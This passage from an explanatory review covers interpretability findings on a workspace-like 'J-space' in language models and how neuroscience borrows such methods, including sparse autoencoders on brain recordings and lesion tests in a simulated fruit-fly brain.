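The swap covered the question but not the passage, so the model could still have got the language from the passage when it continued the text. But it could also have used the passage when it named the language, and there its answer followed the swap. The two tasks therefore seem to use different representations of the same fact.

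"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap did not affect. So, as with decoders, finding a word in the lens does not prove that the model is using it.

In another experiment, line length appeared in the lens only when the model needed to report it. Models track line length so they can break lines in the right place. While Claude continued a passage with regular line breaks, the lens showed no numbers. When Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Claude broke its lines.

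In a much larger removal, the researchers deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for words that the model was already likely to say next, so that the test would not just block its output. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a passage. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic.

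Some of these differences may reflect the length of the answer. Small errors can build up over a sonnet, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one token. Length can't explain the failure on two-step questions, though, because their answers are also short. The results on school mathematics problems fit the researchers' account particularly well. The deletion reduced the model's performance much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

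The weak point is the definition of "automatic". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that does not need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks can do without it would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot reliably predict which tasks will need the J-space. Such predictions would be a much stronger test of the claim.

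### Capacity and connections

The J-space has workspace-like content only in the middle of the model, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that, the lens's output is mostly unreadable. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next token.

The researchers estimated that a typical activation in the middle layers contains about 25 active J-lens vectors. They reconstructed the activation by adding vectors one at a time and stopped when the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The estimate counts word directions, not separate ideas. After a list of several animals, for example, the lens contained many animal names that had not yet appeared in the list. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of them were present at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

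The theory also requires broadcast, meaning that many parts of the system can use the workspace's contents. MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Some of this difference follows from how the vectors are chosen, because a direction can influence later words only if later layers respond to it.

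Removing particular attention heads gave more direct evidence. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copied J-lens vectors from one token to another. In a separate task, they added a concept to the model's activations while it read a question, then asked the model what it detected. Ablating the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce correct reports.

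None of these experiments shows that the rest of the network consists of modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence for separate, encapsulated processors outside the J-space. The domain-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found are candidates, but they share many tasks with other neurons, and nothing suggests that they are encapsulated. To test the theory's main idea, researchers would have to check whether one specialised group of neurons puts a result into the J-space and another group uses it.

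### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept parallels with the brain's workspace in reportability, limited capacity, broad connections, flexible use, and the split between deliberate and automatic processing. They are particularly interested that the J-space emerged in training without anyone building it in, and suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for flexible processing. Their commentary is informed but not fully independent, because they helped develop the theory under test and exchanged drafts and ideas with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the research.

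They also describe four differences:

| | Workspace in the brain | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Probably neurons with long axons | Directions across ordinary units |
| Persistence | Loops keep activity going | One pass through the layers for each token |
| Entry | Sudden ignition | Sudden change shown in some tests |
| Capacity | Usually three or four items in working memory | About 25 word directions, but fewer ideas |

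The difference in cells resembles the earlier contrast between specialised neurons and specialised subspaces. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain probably has dedicated cells, because physical wiring limits which cells can connect. But they note that recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex contain hints of a code made of overlapping directions there too, and they want larger recordings to settle the question.

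They consider the lack of sustained recurrence a key difference from the brain. A transformer is inactive unless it has input to process, so it has no equivalent of the brain's spontaneous activity at rest. Two features partly make up for this. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in mental arithmetic, and each word the model writes becomes part of its next input.

Their doubts about ignition led to a new experiment. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the inputs for two countries, and gradually changed the proportions. The activation also changed gradually in the early layers. From the layer where the J-space becomes active, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The researchers measured this in the full activation as well as through the lens, so the switch is not just a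 product of their method.

This matches one part of ignition well. In people, however, the same borderline stimulus can produce either outcome on different trials. A transformer normally computes the same activations each time it receives the same input, so the researchers looked for both outcomes across different sentences. Ignition in the brain also maintains a widespread state over time, which a single pass cannot do.

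It is less clear whether concepts compete for space. The model could hold two concepts at once when instructed to, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache call the loss of performance moderate and say it is still uncertain whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

### Tests borrowed from studies of people

Dehaene and Naccache propose giving language models the tests that researchers use to study conscious processing in people. One is trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another that comes after a gap of a second or two. This learning requires awareness, whereas people can learn the link without awareness when the stimuli overlap in time.

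Lindsey suggested a version with words. For example, every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", and the number of unrelated words in between varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The theory predicts this pattern in a brain, which has to keep the first word active, but the pattern is more surprising in a transformer, because its attention heads can access the first word directly.

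Another test requires people to avoid an obvious response. The researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early layers of the workspace barely affected the first task, but made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often in the second. Removing it from later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. The vector therefore helps the model suppress the word in early layers and produce it in later ones. A method that only promoted or blocked words would not produce this difference.

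The local-global test uses sequences such as AAAAB, whose last item breaks the local pattern but fits the overall one if every sequence ends that way. People can detect local violations even in sleep or coma, but detecting violations of the overall pattern depends on consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. The one suggestive result so far is that when the model was told not to think about something and the concept appeared in the lens anyway, "damn" or words for failure often appeared too. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction may have caused this, rather than the failure.

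### What the lens can miss

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words, and a more abstract concept may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how the items it lists are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

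The method may also create some of the structure it appears to find. Early layers may look empty because they are furthest from the output, which makes an average of linear effects least likely to be accurate there. The blended-country experiment is partial evidence against this explanation, since the full activation changed at the same depth.

A larger gap is that nobody has explained how information enters the J-space. Global workspace theory describes a single limited space that contents compete to enter. Many separate word directions could each be reportable and useful for reasoning without sharing such a space. In the list experiments, a new category quickly displaced the old one, which suggests some competition but doesn't show what controls it.

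### Results from other models

Anthropic released code for the lens, and other groups have applied it to models with different designs. Wang and Reid (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) used it to study whether recurrence changes the workspace. They compared an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, with two looped models, which reuse layers. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times for each token, and Huginn ran a core of four layers 16 times in these tests. They ran eleven kinds of causal experiment and found a workspace in the repeated layers of both looped models.

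Reusing layers did not produce the lasting state that the brain's loops are supposed to maintain. Ouro rebuilt the contents of its workspace in every loop. It represented "Italy" in successive loops when given a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, but the lens could not carry the concept from one loop to the next. An intervention therefore had to continue through all the remaining loops, or the model restored the original concept. Huginn kept its contents through all 16 repetitions, but only by recomputing them from the input in each one. Its reports also depended on where a concept came from. When researchers tried to redirect a concept into words, they succeeded 98% of the time if Huginn had computed the concept itself, but Huginn named none of the 97 concepts that they inserted from outside.

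Wang and Reid also give reasons to be cautious about small lens studies. Two of their results disappeared when they replaced a simple list of the top eight words with the sparse combinations that define the J-space. In another experiment, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did. The forum post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result in a much older model. That may mean the workspace appears only in more capable models, since GPT-2 small can do very little of the reasoning the J-space is supposed to support.

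Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that process both images and text. They could read objects and colours from individual patches of an image before the model combined it with a question. Later in processing, the question changed which concepts were easiest to read. Swapping concepts redirected answers that required several steps of reasoning, and the effect was generally larger when they represented a concept with several words instead of one. This supports the view that single tokens capture only part of the workspace.

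The pattern held across several families of models, although their internal organisation differed. These studies tested models from outside Anthropic but used Anthropic's lens, so any bias in the lens could affect them all. Huang and Wang also followed a model through training. Concepts became readable early, but the model learned to select the ones relevant to a question only later, so readable concepts alone are not enough to identify a workspace.

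## What can neuroscience take from work on artificial networks?

The workspace research has already given neuroscientists a specific thing to look for in the prefrontal cortex, a code of overlapping directions. Interpretability methods may also help them. Researchers have used methods related to sparse autoencoders to break down brain recordings. They have also simulated lesions in a model of a whole fly brain and checked many of the results in living flies. Other applications, such as causal mediation analysis in a living brain, are still mostly proposals.

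### Splitting one neuron's response into parts

A midbrain dopamine neuron may fire both because something grabs the animal's attention (salience) and because a reward is better than expected (reward prediction error). Both signals can fall within the same short burst of spikes, and averaging over trials hides how the mixture varies between them. Common methods such as principal component analysis find patterns across the whole recording but can't separate the local parts of one cell's response.

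Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, introduced a method for this called DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning). It assumes that each event adds a response with a characteristic shape, called a kernel. In its simplest form, the expected activity at time *t* is

*b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ(*t* − *t*ᵢ),

where *b* is the baseline, and event *i* happens at time *t*ᵢ with strength *a*ᵢ and kernel *h*ᵢ. DUNL looks for an explanation with few events. Suppose a neuron has an early salience kernel and a later value kernel, and its baseline is zero:

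| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience kernel | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Value kernel | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Trial A: salience 1, value 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Trial B: salience 2, value 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 14 |

A researcher who only counted spikes would think the two trials were the same, but one who used the kernels could recover the two strengths from the shape of the response.

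In practice the kernels are unknown too. An ordinary fitting procedure would guess the strengths, compare the predicted response with the recording, correct the guess and repeat. DUNL turns each repetition into a layer of a network and learns the kernels by training that network. Because the network's weights are the kernels, researchers know what the weights represent from the start, whereas they have to work out what a language model's weights represent after training.

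Tolooshams and colleagues used DUNL to separate salience from reward prediction error in dopamine neurons. They also used it to detect events in recordings from the thalamus during whisker stimulation, and to describe how responses differ between neurons in the olfactory cortex. Some of the same researchers later used DUNL in *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, where they learned one kernel for each neuron and gave the program the time of each odour pulse. This is easier than having to find the events as well, so the study is better evidence that DUNL is practical than that it can discover unknown events.

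DUNL is a sparse autoencoder, but it wasn't borrowed from research on language models. Demba Ba, one of its developers, writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models only after the group's work. Both uses grew out of the older idea of sparse coding. Both also have the weakness that a person usually has to label the components afterwards. Ba leaves open whether these are the "ground-truth" components. Ba proposes studying brains and artificial networks on puzzles and games, whose clear rules limit the possible algorithms.

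### Sparse autoencoders on brain recordings

Other projects have taken the method directly from interpretability. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* cites the method's success there as the motivation for its software, NLDisco. In tests on artificial data with known features, NLDisco recovered those features. This is like testing a circuit method on a planted algorithm, and it doesn't show how well the software works on a real brain.

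*BrainExplore* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on brain scans of people looking at pictures. Only about 10,000 measured scans were available, so the study added about 120,000 that another model had predicted from pictures. Many voxels are so noisy that this model predicted values close to zero for them, so the predicted scans looked different from the measured ones. The study therefore used a separate encoder for each kind of scan and a shared decoder, so that both drew on the same dictionary of patterns. Because more than nine tenths of the training data came from a model, a pattern in the dictionary could reflect that model's biases. The best check would be to look for the pattern in new measured scans.

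In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing or doing from recordings of its visual cortex. The training data came from 256 mice. In the task they analysed, mice watched striped patterns drifting in one of eight directions at one of five speeds. The autoencoder converted the 64 numbers in the transformer's last hidden layer into 192 features, and the best version kept 20 active at a time.

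This reduced accuracy somewhat. The original transformer identified both the direction and the speed about 45% of the time, and the version with the autoencoder did so more than 40% of the time (guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed). But the features were more selective. The median feature responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for the original numbers. Some features responded mainly to recordings from one genetic type of inhibitory neuron, although nobody had trained the transformer to tell the types apart. Ablating the features for a variable made the transformer worse at processing that variable.

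These ablations were done in the transformer, not the mouse, so they show what the decoder uses to read the brain, which may differ from what the brain itself uses. Freeman and colleagues also worked out each feature's preferred pattern from the transformer's predictions, giving most weight to confident ones. If the transformer confuses two directions, a feature could appear to prefer the wrong one.

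*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) trained autoencoders on vision models, then matched the resulting features to brain scans. Saha and colleagues similarly matched subspaces of language models to the brain's language areas. Such comparisons can suggest what a brain area represents, but they don't decompose the brain itself, because the features and subspaces come from the models.

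### Lesions in a simulated fly brain

The strongest results so far come from a simulation. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and if input pushes the voltage up to −45, the neuron fires and resets. Between spikes, the voltage *v* and the synaptic input *g* follow

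d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5,

with time in milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps by 0.275 for each synapse between the two cells, or falls by that amount if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. For example, a spike that arrives through 100 synapses raises *g* by 27.5. Because *g* fades quickly, the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts at its peak. The cell needs a rise of 7, so one such spike isn't enough, but two at the same moment are.

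The researchers didn't train the model. They took the number of synapses from the wiring diagram and used another program's predictions of which neurons are inhibitory. Except for the 0.275, they took all the other constants from earlier work. When they shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar-sensing neurons activated a key feeding neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were correct.

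That neuron, MN9, helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. To find the circuit, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates from 10 to 200 spikes per second and listed the 200 neurons that responded most. They then activated each of these alone to see whether it could drive MN9. In a separate set of simulations, they kept the sugar signal on and silenced the 200 one at a time. They counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth at any of eight signal strengths. They found 47 neurons that could drive MN9, of which 14 were also required.

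Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types in living flies that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can drive MN9. It was less accurate at predicting the effects of silencing them. Five of the ten are required for feeding in real flies, but only three of those passed the model's threshold.

The researchers also ran a new test on 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. They activated each type with light and watched whether the proboscis moved:

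| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Will extend | 10 | 1 |
| Will not extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 87% of them, because only 14 types made the proboscis move. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding this screen, 84% did.

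The model correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, though less strongly than the neurons for bitter tastes. Researchers had previously thought that Ir94e neurons helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated the Ir94e neurons with light, flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar but still extended it to strong sugar. Activating the bitter neurons prevented extension to either.

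The model's failures also suggest what it is missing. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom connects to another inhibitory cell, which connects to a cell that drives feeding, so the researchers suspect that Phantom works by blocking that inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so there is no ongoing inhibition to block. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the simulation leaves out. Disabling a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea cells had the same effect as silencing the cells.

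Sapkal and colleagues have since used the same model to study walking. They activated walking neurons together with the sugar-sensing neurons, which inhibit walking, and correctly identified neurons that regulate it. Other researchers are adding detail to the map. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) traces the wiring that lets a fly aim its grooming at the part of its head that was touched.

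The search for feeding neurons silenced one neuron at a time, so it could miss neurons that can replace one another. Silencing a neuron mattered least when the sugar signal was strong, which Shiu and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. Testing every pair among the 200 neurons would take 19,900 simulations at each signal strength. Attribution patching, a circuit-discovery tool developed on language models, could narrow down the pairs. However, it requires gradients, which the model doesn't directly provide because a spike either happens or doesn't. Researchers would need a smooth approximation of the model to choose candidate pairs, which they could then test in the original.

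### Causal mediation in a living brain

Causal mediation analysis is much harder in an animal. Suppose a mouse licks left when it sees vertical stripes and right when it sees horizontal ones, and researchers think brain area A passes on the decision. To measure the indirect effect, they would record A during a trial with vertical stripes, then show horizontal stripes while forcing A to repeat the recorded activity. If the mouse now licks left, A can carry the decision. To measure the direct effect, they would show vertical stripes while holding A at its activity for horizontal ones. Any remaining tendency to lick left must come by another route.

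The researchers would need to record all the relevant cells in A, then excite some and quieten others with the original timing. During the second trial, they would have to record both A, to check that they had reproduced the pattern, and the areas that receive its signals. They would also need many repeats, because a brain's response to the same picture varies each time.

Optical methods already provide some of these abilities. Researchers can image the activity of many neurons while aiming light at individual cells they choose. But they can usually reach only a small share of an area's cells, the imaging is slower than the spikes, and it is difficult to excite some cells while silencing their neighbours. Researchers therefore cannot yet replay an area's full activity.

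The fly model suggests a coarser, more practical version. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate the grooming neuron, although the synapse counts suggest that both groups should activate it. Shiu and colleagues confirmed the prediction by exciting each group with light while imaging the grooming neuron. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three cells that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three lets JO-F activate it.

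To test this explanation in a fly, researchers would have to excite JO-F and silence the three inhibitory cells while recording the grooming neuron. Shiu and colleagues had not yet done this. Silencing the cells would test whether they mediate JO-F's effect, without researchers having to replay a pattern of activity.

### Can prediction stand in for explanation?

The fly model is useful partly because it predicts the effects of interventions, whereas many newer models of the brain only have to predict recordings. In *Trading places*, a March 2026 essay in The Transmitter, the Harvard psychologist and neuroscientist Samuel Gershman describes a swap in which neuroscientists are adopting machine learning's emphasis on prediction while machine learning researchers are adopting neuroscience's search for causal mechanisms. One example of neuroscience's emphasis on prediction is Brain-Score, a project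 that ranks artificial networks by how well they predict neural responses.

Gershman uses the drug L-DOPA to explain why prediction isn't enough. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might predict from a patient's headaches that the drug is working. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away but the benefit remains, so the prediction fails. A causal relation is one that still holds after interventions like this. Gershman adds that finding such a relation doesn't by itself reveal the mechanism, and that researchers still have to measure and manipulate the parts between cause and effect.

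Some neuroscientists are content with prediction. The philosopher Bryce Gessell recalls in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience* that Jack Gallant, whose laboratory is known for decoding pictures from brain scans, claimed to care only about prediction, not explanation. An essay in The Transmitter's *The big picture* series argues that neuroscientists should accept the brain's complexity and train large models on vast amounts of data. Settling for prediction is reasonable for someone building a device that reads a paralysed person's intended movements, as long as the device keeps working when conditions change.

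Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, thinks artificial networks involve a trade-off. They predict the responses of visual and motor neurons far better than older hand-built models did, but scientists learn less from them about how the neurons work. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, makes a similar argument about compression. Hodgkin and Huxley described the nerve impulse with four variables, few enough for a person to reason with. A large network trained on recordings provides no such compact description, so researchers have to study the network as well. Zador's example is a sparse autoencoder fitted to a transformer trained on brain data.

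Zador's best evidence is a study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to infer the force of gravity, its answers were nonsensical, and the law they implied changed with the sample of data. It had learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems it had seen. A model of the motor cortex could likewise predict neurons' firing accurately without revealing what the circuit computes.

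The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an underlying law, but it doesn't rule out that a large model could help someone find one. Jessica Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021) discusses the common complaint that using a neural network to model the brain replaces "one black box with another". Suppose a network trained to recognise sounds predicts activity in the auditory cortex better than any hand-built model. Scientists then have two systems they don't understand, but they can inspect every number in the artificial one, and it may become easier to understand as methods improve.

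Thompson also warns against confusing an explanation with the feeling of having understood something. People can feel that they understand a theory that is wrong, and a true explanation of the brain may be too complicated to feel satisfying. This is a fair objection to treating simplicity as proof, but it doesn't refute Zador's claim that simple theories are easier to apply in new areas, since a simple theory can be useful without being the whole truth.

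Predictive models can also help to rule explanations out. Very different networks often fit the same brain data equally well. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte review a way to distinguish them using "controversial" stimuli, for which the models make different predictions (summarised in Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, 2026). Suppose one model represents a neuron as a detector of round things and another as a detector of orange things. Both predict a strong response to an orange. The neuron's responses to a blue ball and an orange brick would show which model is wrong.

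### Is circuit mapping enough?

Gershman doubts that circuit mapping is an adequate form of explanation in either field, at least with present tools. Gershman cites localisation illusions in artificial networks, the failure of standard methods on a microprocessor, and the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

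Another of these warnings concerns neuroscientists' common practice of summarising the activity of a population of neurons with a few dimensions. Studies of artificial networks have found summaries that describe a model's behaviour well on its training data but fail on a new kind of data. A summary of motor cortex activity made while a monkey reaches for targets might fail in the same way once the monkey starts to climb. A separate essay in the *Big picture* series argues that the mechanistic framework itself is too narrow to capture how brains produce behaviour over time.

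The worst case may be unusual. Shiu and colleagues tested a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, yet experiments in living flies still confirmed most of their predictions. Researchers studying language models have had similar successes, such as predicting from a circuit that a model would fail on long nested lists. In both cases the behaviour was narrow, and the researchers used the circuit to predict something they had not yet observed.

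Even an accurate map of a circuit may not explain why it is arranged as it is. The fly model predicts that sugar activates 377 neurons and water activates 391, with 250 in common. Experiments supported the overlap, and silencing the sugar-sensing neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. To suggest a reason for this arrangement, Shiu and colleagues had to draw on other evidence that hunger mainly adjusts the sugar-sensing neurons and thirst adjusts the water-sensing ones. They suggest that a fly can therefore respond to each need separately at the senses while using much of the same circuit to eat or drink.
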